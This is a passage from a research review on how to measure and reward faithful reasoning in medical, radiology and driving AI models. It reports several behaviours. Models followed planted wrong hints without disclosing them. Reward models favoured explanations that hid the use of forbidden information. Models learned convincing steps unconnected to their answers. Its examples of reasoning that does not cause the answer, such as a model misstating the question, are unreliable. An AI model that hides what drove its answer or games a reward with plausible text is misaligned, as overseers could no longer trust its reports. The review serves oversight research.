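- Reasoning recall = the average of this figure over all cases

A judge model decides whether each of the clinicians' reasons appears in the text. A physician who checked 89 of these decisions agreed with 84.

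In one case, a patient with Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other causes. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning, which here means further training on cases from the dataset:

| Cause that the clinicians ruled out | Their grounds | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
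|---|---|---|---|
| Return of Wilson disease | No sign of abnormal copper | Recalled | Recalled |
| Side effect of tacrolimus, a drug against transplant rejection | Its level had not risen before the psychosis began | Missed | Recalled |
| Drug use or another illness | No evidence of either | Missed | Recalled |
| Recall | | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Model's diagnosis | | Post-transplant psychosis | Schizophrenia |

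The second text is clearly better, but it contains a mistake that cannot lower its recall score. The model's text also raises the possibility that the patient had stopped taking the medication and was rejecting the new liver, but rules this out because the tacrolimus level was low. Missing doses would be expected to cause a low level.

The mistake goes unpenalized because Wu and colleagues do not score precision, the share of the model's reasons that are also in the reference. They had good reason to omit it, since case reports rarely list every consideration and a precision score would penalize a model for sound reasons that the clinicians left out. But without it, a longer answer has more chances to match a reference reason, with no penalty for the reasons that don't match. Recall rose with the length of the reasoning (r = 0.79 across models). This correlation doesn't prove padding, because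 longer reasoning may be better, but a model that briefly dismissed a long list of diseases would probably score well.

OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, naming the right diagnosis at least once in ten attempts in 64.5% of cases, compared with 48.0% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall of the original models, 64.2%, but o3 has no recall score because OpenAI does not release its full reasoning. Wu and colleagues could have scored the explanation that o3 shows its users, since a match score requires only a text. They declined because they reasonably wanted to score the reasoning that informs the diagnosis. But recall doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning informed its diagnoses either, and they didn't test whether the diagnoses depended on it.

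The fine-tuning results are the best argument here for clinicians' references. Besides the test set, Wu and colleagues used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that were not in the training data. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning, and a diagnosis counts as right if it came up in any of ten attempts:

| Model | Reasoning recall | Right diagnosis, test set | Right diagnosis, NEJM cases |
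|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 40.7 → 52.2 | 38.2 → 50.1 | 29.5 → 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 → 48.5 | 33.2 → 47.9 | 21.2 → 30.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4 → 48.6 | 28.7 → 42.5 | 12.3 → 25.2 |

All three models became better at diagnosis, even on cases from another source, so the references evidently contain useful medical information. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reasons. Llama's accuracy rose by almost 15 points and its recall by about 3, but the study has no comparison model trained on the same diagnoses without the reasons. The DriveMind experiments included that comparison for driving, and the reasoning did not improve the plans.

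Models with higher recall also tended to be more accurate (r = 0.71). Part of this correlation may come from how Wu and colleagues chose the text to score. Whenever at least one of a model's ten attempts was correct, they scored the text of a correct attempt, so more of the recall measurements for the more accurate models came from correct attempts.

### What agreement with experts measures

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, introduced MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 hard medical questions for which experts wrote out the reasoning step by step. A judge model checks whether each step appears in the tested model's explanation, and the score is the share of steps it finds. The range in each row below covers the twelve models that they tested:

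| Automatic score | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|
| Judge with the reference steps | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without a reference | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Text similarity (BLEU, BERTScore and others) | −0.17 to 0.45 |

This method is clearly better than BLEU for anyone who has references and a capable judge. But the experts also checked for each annotated step, so the high correlation shows that a judge can find the steps on a list about as well as a doctor can, not whether the list is a good standard. The judge without a reference had to determine which steps a question required, which is a different task.

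The judge needs to be capable. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same explanations to different judges, the larger models scored them between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models scored them between 0.70 and 0.89.

MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score, 0.769, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. The most accurate model, o3, answered 69.2% correctly but had a lower reasoning score. A question about which bacterium likely caused a patient's pneumonia, caught a week into a hospital stay, suggests how this can happen. Llama-3.3-70B recognized that the infection was bacterial and caught in hospital, which earned it two of the three steps, but it named the wrong bacterium. It missed the step that decides the question, that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in such patients. The score gives all steps equal weight, just as token F1 counts "a" as much as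 "empty-handed".

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, partly make up for what recall misses. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 cases and a recall score called completeness, and it also checks the model's steps against medical sources online. This factuality check might well catch the error about the low tacrolimus level. Around 90% or more of the steps were factually correct, though the models often left out important ones. Qiu and colleagues scored the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1's answer separately from the thinking before it. A model can thus give two accounts of one diagnosis, and neither completeness nor factuality shows which, if either, is faithful.

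### Reasons taken from radiology reports

Chest X-rays allow a closer comparison, because a classifier can output the findings it detects as well as its diagnosis. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, built MIMIC-NLE, a set of 38,003 reference explanations, from more than 200,000 radiology reports. They extracted sentences in which a radiologist had already given a reason, so no one had to write new explanations.

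A labelling program first lists the conditions mentioned in each sentence. Twelve rules then determine whether the sentence is an explanation and which condition is the evidence. If a sentence mentions both consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air) and pneumonia, the rules treat the consolidation as evidence for the pneumonia. For less dependable pairs of conditions, the sentence must also contain a phrase such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for". One of the researchers checked 100 of the extracted explanations and found 92 correct.

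Kayser and colleagues knew that text-similarity scores work badly for explanations, so they added an evidence score. It is the share of generated explanations that name exactly the same findings as the reference. A clinician also rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from:

| Source of the explanation | Evidence score | BERTScore | Clinician's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
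| Radiologists' reports | – | – | 3.20 |
| RATCHET | 74.7 | 77.6 | 2.90 |
| DPT | 74.9 | 77.3 | 2.66 |
| TieNet | 78.0 | 78.0 | 2.60 |

TieNet had the highest score on both match measures, but the clinician rated it lowest. With one clinician and 50 images, the small differences in rating could be chance. Still, TieNet probably got its high evidence score because most of the references cite lung opacity, an area that looks whiter than it should, so a model can do well by mentioning an opacity almost every time.

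The clinician rated the references themselves at only 3.20, partly because of ordinary disagreement between doctors and partly because some radiologists had compared the X-ray with an earlier one that neither the clinician nor the models had. A model's statement that an opacity has grown since the last scan may match the radiologist's sentence perfectly, but it cannot be the model's own reason, because the model was given only one image.

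### Scoring against the classifier's own findings

*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) changed the evidence score to compare the findings in each explanation with the findings that the classifier itself predicted. If a radiologist cites an opacity as the sign of pneumonia, but the classifier predicts pneumonia without detecting any opacity, an explanation of the classifier's prediction shouldn't mention one. The new score also averages over the types of finding, so that opacity no longer dominates.

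Their main experiments are post-hoc, meaning that they trained the classifier first and then kept it fixed while a second network learned to explain it. The second network produced 1,038 explanations for the test images. The classifier's diagnosis and findings agreed with the reference in only 128 of these cases. In the other 910, an explanation that reproduced the radiologist's labels would have misstated the classifier's predictions.

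That is an agreement rate of 12%, and such low agreement gives imitation a large advantage on a match score. A better classifier would have a higher rate. This one had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Rio-Torto and colleagues trained the explaining network with only five reference explanations per diagnosis. One part of the training objective makes its output resemble those references in general, without pairing any X-ray with a particular sentence. A second part is meant to make it faithful:

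1. A network turns the explanation into an artificial image.
2. The classifier processes that image.
3. The training penalizes differences between the classifier's internal features for the artificial image and for the original X-ray.

The features should be harder to reproduce from an explanation that leaves out what the classifier detected. Adding this second part raised the evidence score from 7.6 to 9.3 out of 100, while similarity to the references fell from 50.4 to 47.5.

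Both changes are in the direction one would expect if matching the radiologist conflicts with describing the classifier, but they are weak evidence. When the researchers retrained the full system with different random seeds, the standard deviation was about 1.2 for the evidence score and 3.4 for similarity, so both changes could be largely noise. An evidence score of 9.3 is also very low, especially since the explaining network receives the classifier's predicted findings as part of its input.

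Even a perfect evidence score would leave a question open. The classifier predicts "opacity" and "pneumonia" side by side, so an explanation that cites the opacity agrees with the classifier's outputs, but the opacity need not be what led it to predict pneumonia. To get closer to the cause, Rio-Torto and colleagues ran a deletion test. Another model finds the part of the X-ray that the explanation describes, the researchers mask that part, and the classifier runs again:

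| System | Evidence score | Diagnosis changed (%) | Average change in the classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a reference for every image | 10.4 | 97.6 | 0.57 |
| WeNLEX, fixed classifier | 9.4 | 91.5 | 0.33 |
| WeNLEX, classifier trained jointly | 10.6 | 95.7 | 0.32 |

The fully supervised baseline, which learned to copy radiologists' explanations, did best on the deletion test. This is some evidence against the view that such training gives plausible but unfaithful explanations. But the comparison is imperfect because the baseline's classifier learned together with its explaining network, so it is a different classifier with different predictions and may simply be more sensitive to masking.

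The test may also be too easy. An early version of WeNLEX had an evidence score of only 4.9, yet masking the regions it described still changed 94.7% of the diagnoses. It may hardly matter which region is masked. Masking an unrelated region of the same size would have tested this.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

When a medical question is written as text, a tester can delete exactly the finding that a model cited. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. Each model answered in up to five steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

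Afolabi and colleagues describe this as removing a reasoning step, but they edited the question and the model then reasoned from the start again, so it is an input-change test. The answer changed in only 10% to 12% of the tests. They conclude that the answers often do not depend on the stated steps.

Their own example suggests another reason. A baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells with large pockets full of microbes, which together point to a rare inherited syndrome. When the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the other two signs remained. A good doctor would make the same diagnosis either way, and would be right to cite the infections as a reason.

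Afolabi and colleagues also argue that the removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. They base this on two rates with very different denominators:

| Model | Right at first | Share of tests on these that made the answer wrong | Wrong at first | Share of tests on these that made the answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 8 | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 14 | 14% |
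| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89 | 9% | 11 | 22% |

ChatGPT-5 lost about 4.6 correct answers (5% of 92 questions) and gained only about 2.5 (31% of 8). The other two models also lost more than they gained, so average accuracy fell for all three. The high rates in the last column probably mean that the models were unsure about the questions they got wrong, so almost any change could flip their answers.

Uncertainty of this kind also complicates a larger study. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 questions from the same exam collection. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time:

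- Causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, and five of the six models showed a statistically significant gap in this direction. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the right answer through a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language.

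Redundancy could also produce the same gap. Models tend to answer correctly when several findings in a case point to the same answer, and losing one finding matters least in those cases. Bolla and colleagues list leftover clues among their limitations.

Random variation could also raise the score. The score was higher on questions where a model's answers varied from run to run (the correlation between consistency and the score was −0.466). If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, two runs on the same question will disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. If the removal test samples answers the same way, a concept with no influence will therefore look causal 42% of the time. Bolla and colleagues measured how consistent the answers were but did not subtract this effect from the score.

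Their worked example raises the same doubt. GPT-4o-mini read about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and one of the five concepts it cited was DiGeorge syndrome. The model inferred that diagnosis. The case as printed doesn't name it, so there was apparently little to remove, yet the answer changed.

A fairer test would remove all the cited findings together and compare the effect with that of removing uncited findings. Matton and colleagues came closer to this by measuring the effect of every concept in a question. Redundancy doesn't account for their case of the collapsed cheerleader, in which no explanation mentioned the most influential concept.

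### Wrong hints and lay readers

Redundancy is no excuse in another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, in which they added a sentence to each question claiming that a particular wrong option was correct:

| Model | Accuracy without hint (%) | Accuracy with wrong hint (%) | Chose the hinted option (%) | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 of 100 |
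| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 of 100 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 of 100 |

The models could answer most of these questions correctly without the hint. With it, they usually gave the wrong answer, and two of the three never explained the switch, so a reader would have had no warning. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint more often, but it followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it.

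The zeros may be slightly too low, because the researchers searched for set phrases containing the word "hint" and would have missed a remark such as "as you indicated". The prompt also limited the explanation to a few sentences. A model that accepts a plain statement about the right answer may be deferring to a user who seems to know. Even so, the explanations are inadequate for a doctor, who would read a medical argument for an answer that the model had taken from the prompt.

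A subtler influence had almost no effect. When the right answer to every worked example was option B, the models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of test questions. Older models had been vulnerable to this pattern, so success on one kind of bias test is weak evidence of success on another.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. All ratings run from 1 to 5:

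| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The laypeople trusted the three models almost equally, although the physicians saw clear differences in accuracy. The laypeople found Gemini the easiest to understand, but the physicians rated it lowest for accuracy and completeness. ChatGPT's answers tended to be less accurate (r = −0.37) and less complete (r = −0.38) when they were easier to understand. These two correlations are uncertain, because they come from only 30 answers and are among 45 that the researchers calculated. A cap on the length of Claude's answers may have lowered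 its score for completeness.

Afolabi and colleagues present the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the questions and answers, so they could judge little beyond correctness. The comparison is better evidence for using expert references. Patients cannot easily tell an accurate medical answer from a merely readable one, so a match with a clinician's reasoning would give them some protection.

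### Does the written reasoning matter?

The largest of the medical audits is *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, in which Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected about 364,000 outputs from 14 models. In one part, they changed a clinical detail in the question, for example by negating a symptom, swapping "mild" and "severe" or altering the patient's age. They then checked whether the model's new reasoning mentioned the changed detail and whether its answer changed. These are the percentages for the 11 open models, with the figures for the other two cells worked out by subtraction:

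| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9 | 16.6 |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate. Keeping the answer was usually right, although the name suggests a failure. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The rate therefore depends mainly on whether the reasoning mentions the new detail, and a short, sensible explanation might leave out a patient's age if it was irrelevant to the question.

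Some cases are worse than an omission. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug. The model misstated the question in its reasoning, so a reader who compared the reasoning with the question would have reason to distrust it.

Xu and colleagues also edited the models' reasoning by cutting it short, deleting steps or replacing important words, and then let the model continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero. Asking nine open models to answer without written reasoning also made little difference (a median of 0.4 points). These models evidently did not need to write out their reasoning to answer exam questions, much like the model Lanham and colleagues tested on easy science questions.

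Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it does not cause the answer. They say this is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, which also requires the text to misdescribe what did cause the answer. Most of the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers could not calculate the decoupling rate for the three commercial models because they had stored only those models' answers.

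A study of medical image models suggests the opposite. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning about a scan, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding, so that the reasoning implied a different answer. They then made the model answer immediately. LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in 73.5% of the eligible cases and MedGemma in 61.6%.

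The result depended heavily on where the edited text appeared. When Bhowal and colleagues presented it as outside evidence rather than in the model's own reasoning, the figures fell to 33.3% for LLaVA-Med and 55.9% for MedGemma. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer only 16.0% of the time when they labelled the text as its own earlier finding.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Xu and colleagues let the models keep reasoning after the edit, with the original question in view, so a model could repair the damage before it answered. Bhowal and colleagues gave the models no chance to do this, and their result shows that written reasoning can control an answer once it is in place. The larger audit by Xu and colleagues shows that models can often reach their answers without relying on the written reasoning.

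A high figure in the image study is not entirely good either, because the scan still showed the original finding and a careful model should detect the contradiction. Both models followed the text more when a plain grey image replaced the scan, so the scan had at least some influence on them. They were least likely to follow edits that switched left and right, but the experiment doesn't show whether they checked the side against the scan or gave it little weight.

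## What happens when a score becomes a training reward

Unlike a benchmark score, a training reward changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same input, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward is a match score, training will probably favour the imitator described earlier over the faithful explainer.

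### The reward in Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA describes a reward of this kind in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on one of the driving VLAs that Manalu and colleagues later tested. It has three parts:

- Reasoning: a large reasoning model reads the camera image, the reference reasoning and the planner's reasoning, and grades the agreement from 0 to 5.
- Fit: a set of rules works out what the text says the car will do and compares this with the planned path. The score is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
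- Path quality: collisions, abrupt movements and distance from the human driver's path lower the score.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares outputs for the same scene:

- Advantage of an output = its reward − the average reward of its group

Suppose the reference for the pedestrian scene is "Slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", and four outputs get reasoning grades of 5, 3, 3 and 1. The average is 3, so training on this part of the reward makes the first output more likely and the last less likely.

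Suppose the planner slowed down only because the car was already braking. An explanation giving this reason would get the point for fitting the path but lose marks for reasoning, because the reason in the reference is the pedestrian. An explanation citing the pedestrian would get full marks on both, since the reward includes no check on what caused the path.

NVIDIA took more care over its references than many earlier projects did. Models such as GPT-5 wrote the references for most of the data, and human annotators wrote the rest. Both looked for causes in the two seconds before a decision and used the next six seconds to identify what the driver did. This makes the references less likely to cite an event that the driver could not yet have seen, but they still explain a human's driving rather than the planner's.

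Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning grades by 45% and the fit between reasoning and path by 37%. The training rewarded both qualities, so these gains show that it worked as intended, but not that the reasoning now determines the path.

### Five rewards for one planner

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained their own planner with several competing rewards.

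Their planner describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it with one label for speed and one for steering, and then plans six seconds of driving. Five checks compare these parts:

| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera image and scene description | The text describes a pedestrian who isn't there |
| 2 | Scene description and justification | The justification cites a red light in a scene without one |
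| 3 | Justification and labels | The text argues for yielding, but the label is "pass" |
| 4 | Labels and path | The label is "stop", but the car keeps its speed |
| 5 | Justification and path | The text says the car will slow down, but it speeds up |

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. Foutter and colleagues define a strictly faithful planner as one where each part depends only on the part before it. If someone changed the label from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path would have to turn right. They argue that, with perfect judges, such a planner must pass every check. Passing doesn't prove that a planner is faithful, though, since it could write a coherent account of the crossing while computing its path directly from the image.

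The claim that a faithful explanation must pass the checks also assumes that each part follows sensibly from the last. A planner that brakes because it detects a pedestrian who isn't there fails the first check, even though its text accurately reports why it braked. The checks therefore measure something between correctness and faithfulness.

To turn the checks into a reward, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 outputs, some of them deliberately corrupted, and trained a small model called Pinocchio to predict the labels. On a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of four people 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. For the second check, Gemini was told to compare the justification with the camera image instead of the scene description, so those labels don't quite follow the check's definition.

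The five rewards were:

- Path error: the negative of the average distance from the human driver's path.
- Reference match: a grade from 0 to 5 for agreement with the reference, using Alpamayo-R1's rubric.
- Own path: how much the text raises the probability of the planner's own path, compared with the image alone.
- Swap: how much more probable the path is with the planner's own text than with texts for other manoeuvres.
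- Consistency critic: the sum of log P(consistent) over the five checks, plus the path-error reward and a reward for correct formatting.

The logarithm means that one clear failure can outweigh four passes. The table gives results on about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany, with consistency in percent. It leaves out the third check, which every version passed at least 95% of the time:

| Reward | Path error | All five checks | Image and scene | Scene and justification | Labels and path | Justification and path |
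|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Path error | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Reference match | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Own path | 5.55 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Swap | 4.20 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Consistency critic | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

The critic did best overall with a gain of 33.7 points, but matching gained 29.8. Matching did best on the two checks about the scene, while the critic did best on the fit between reasoning and action. On held-out scenes from the United States, where the training data came from, the overall gap was smaller, with the critic at 64.8% and matching at 62.4%.

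Even this lead is hard to attribute to the kind of reward. Gemini wrote the reference reasoning, labelled the critic's training data and graded the final outputs, so the critic had learned the grader's standard. The match judge was the same small Qwen model without that training. It is also unclear from the description whether the match reward included path error, as the critic's reward did. People checked Gemini's labels only on the sample of 100, so nobody knows whether training produced texts that Gemini wrongly accepts.

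Training with the own-path reward made the planner less consistent, even though this reward is the closest to a reasoning-change test, since it compares the path's probability with and without the text. It rewards any text that makes the path more predictable, including a false description of the scene. The text may have come to influence the path more while becoming less accurate, which would lower the planner's score on the checks. Foutter and colleagues did not edit the trained planners' reasoning, so we don't know which reward produced the most faithful planner.

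They did run an input-change test by adding a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 German scenes. Gemini judged whether the text responded, whether the path responded, and whether both responded in a way that fitted the hazard and each other. Converted from percentages to numbers of scenes, the results were:

| Reward | Text responded | Path responded | Joint response |
|---|---|---|---|
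| Consistency critic | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Reference match | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Path error | 11 | 16 | 3 |

The text and path both responded in 5 of 66 scenes (7.6%) for the critic and 3 (4.5%) for matching, a difference that could easily be chance. If the text and path of the critic's planner had responded independently, we would expect both to respond in about 12 × 21 / 66 = 3.8 scenes. The observed 5 is close to that, so there is little sign here that the planner's text and path respond to hazards together.

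The study is still good evidence against the claim that rewarding matches reinforces only the wrong thing. Rewarding matches doubled the share of consistent outputs, improved the fit between reasoning and path, and produced more accurate descriptions of the scene than the critic did, at least by Gemini's judgment. But a match reward gives the same reward to a text that guides the path as to one that merely accompanies it.

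### Rewards without a reference explanation

A planner can also improve while its text moves away from the reference. In *LaViPlan*, Oh (2025) trained a small model on road construction scenes, first by imitation and then with rewards for path accuracy and correct format. Adding the rewards reduced the average path error from 4.52% to 3.62% of the image size on straighter paths and from 5.66% to 4.83% on more curved ones. But BERTScore against the reference descriptions fell from 0.748 to 0.712, and the share of descriptions that an inference model classed as entailment fell from 44.8% to 37.7%.

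Oh suggests that the new descriptions are shorter and concentrate on cones, barriers and work vehicles, which matter more for planning than a sidewalk. That may be true of many, but the share that contradicted the reference also rose, from 29.9% to 33.1%. Leaving out a sidewalk shouldn't cause a contradiction. With no reward for accurate text, some descriptions may have become worse. The result shows that similarity to the reference is a poor guide to planning, but it doesn't show that the new text guides the path better.

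In medicine, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, rewarded reasoning for its use of evidence. By "faithful" they mean that retrieved medical evidence supports the reasoning, which is closer to correctness. Clinicians helped write the criteria, which a language model then refined into 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model had assessed the relevance of what it found. A judge model applied them to each step, and the training combined two advantages:

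- Advantage of a step = advantage for the final answer + 0.05 × advantage for the step

When each reasoning step was scored, average accuracy over seven medical benchmarks was 47.8% for the smaller model and 61.2% for the larger one, compared with 41.0% and 56.5% when only the final answer earned a reward. This comparison, which the fine-tuning study on clinicians' reasoning lacked, suggests that rewarding good reasoning can improve answers. Giving the whole output one reasoning score instead of scoring each step added only 0.5 and 0.3 points.

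Scores on the medical criteria also rose, which is less surprising because the training rewarded them. These scores don't show whether the answers depended on the cited sources.

### What rewarding appearances does to honesty

A reward can make a model's explanations less honest when an honest one would score lower. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (*Truthful or Fabricated?*, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra questions and a "math book" that contained the solution, and told the model not to use the book. A reward model that received only the prompt and the response scored correct answers highly, but scored them lower if the model admitted using the book. A model could therefore get a higher score by copying the solution and not mentioning it.

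When the researchers chose the highest-scoring of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and the share of explanations that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. However, the accuracy advantage over their baseline shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so this doesn't prove that copying increased. Much of the gain probably came from choosing better answers.

The evidence is clearer in their second task, where the model was told to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the gap over the baseline grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. When Ferreira and colleagues trained models on the reward model's preferences instead of just selecting responses, reliance on the forbidden information grew in seven of eight comparisons, without a matching rise in admissions.

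These rewards did not use reference explanations, but a match reward has the same blind spot. Grading individual steps doesn't necessarily help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learn to write convincing steps unconnected to their final answer. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), notes that supervising the chain of thought can reduce cheating, but that too much optimization may teach a model to hide its intent.

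Ferreira and colleagues proposed giving the reward model the result of an input-change test. They replaced the solution in the book with one to an unrelated problem and checked whether the answer changed. The reward model could then penalize an explanation that hid the copying, and the model being trained produced fewer misleading explanations.

### Rewarding explanations for what they predict

Hase and Potts (2026) built the reward around such a test in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Suppose the prompt for the stick item adds that a Stanford professor thinks the premise entails the hypothesis, and the model gives the same answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first model would answer without the professor's opinion. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right. When a chain fails, the model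 rewrites it to acknowledge the professor's opinion, and training favours the new version over the old one.

On language inference questions with hints, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise succeed by blaming every answer on a hint. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. After training, the model is still sycophantic but admits it. It argues that eating the donut was wrong, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

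On changes without a planted hint, such as asking about a different object, the gain was only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations. Training on one kind of change did not transfer to the other. The method also barely helped with hints that an option was wrong, where a score that balances detections against false alarms rose from 53% to 57%.

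The exact reward matters too. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses this table for an influence that pushes the model towards a particular answer:

| | Reasoning discloses the influence and commits to that answer | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives that answer | +4 | −2 |
| Model gives another answer | −2 | 0 |

The table rewards a model for disclosing an influence that changed its answer and for not mentioning one that didn't. But a model that ignores a misleading hint gets 0, while one that follows the hint and says so gets 4. Used alone, this reward therefore encourages the model to follow misleading hints as well as disclose them.

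Karvonen and colleagues used their edits to real conversations, rather than planted hints, as training data. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new conversations and on hint tests that were not part of the training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the original models' behaviour equally well, so the improvement need not reflect special access to their own reasons.

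Training the models to write full explanations made the larger one better at reporting when a hint had influenced its answer, but not the smaller one. On new conversations, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

An explanation can also become accurate because the behaviour changes to fit it. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, rewarded a model when its stated rule for handling a type of request matched what it did with such requests. Training the explanations raised a separate model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour instead cut the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%, without substantially increasing refusals of harmless ones.

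With this second approach, a developer could choose a good reason from a reference explanation and train the model to act on it rather than only repeat it. For a driving VLA, the developer would reward the planner when its path changes appropriately after someone edits the reason.

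## Which standard oversight needs

The properties that researchers test and reward are useful to different people. A loan officer deciding on one application needs something different from an auditor looking for discrimination, though both may read the same explanation. An overseer can have at least four jobs:

| Job | Overseer's question | Property the explanation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one decision | Is this answer right? | Correctness, with steps that the overseer can verify |
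| Predicting behaviour | What will the model do in other cases? | Simulatability on changed cases |
| Finding an improper influence | Did this factor affect the answer? | Faithfulness about that factor |
| Contesting a decision | Why was I refused, and what can I dispute? | Faithfulness about the main factors, in terms the person can use |

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan to someone who earns €2,500 a month. The bank's policy is to refuse loans when total repayments would exceed 40% of income. The file lists existing repayments of €600 a month, and the new loan would add €500. The model's explanation is "Repayments would take 44% of income, which is above the 40% limit."

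The arithmetic is right, but the file is out of date. The applicant has paid off a loan that accounted for €300 of the €600, so the true figure is 32%. The model also rejects nearly every applicant from this postcode, whatever their repayments, and would have rejected this application at 32% too.

The loan officer's job is to check this one decision. An officer who compares the explanation with recent bank statements will find the closed loan and overrule the model. The officer can check the 44% even though the model never relied on it. A match score would have passed this bad explanation if an annotator had written the reference from the same outdated file. A faithfulness test is also unsuitable here. If the model had refused because of the 44%, its explanation would have been faithful but would not have justified the refusal.

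A manager deciding whether to keep using the model needs to predict what it will do. The explanation suggests that the model would approve the same person if their repayments were at 32%, but it wouldn't. The explanation would still pass a forward simulation test, because anyone who reads that repayments are above the limit can guess that the answer was "refuse". Only a test on changed applications would expose the problem.

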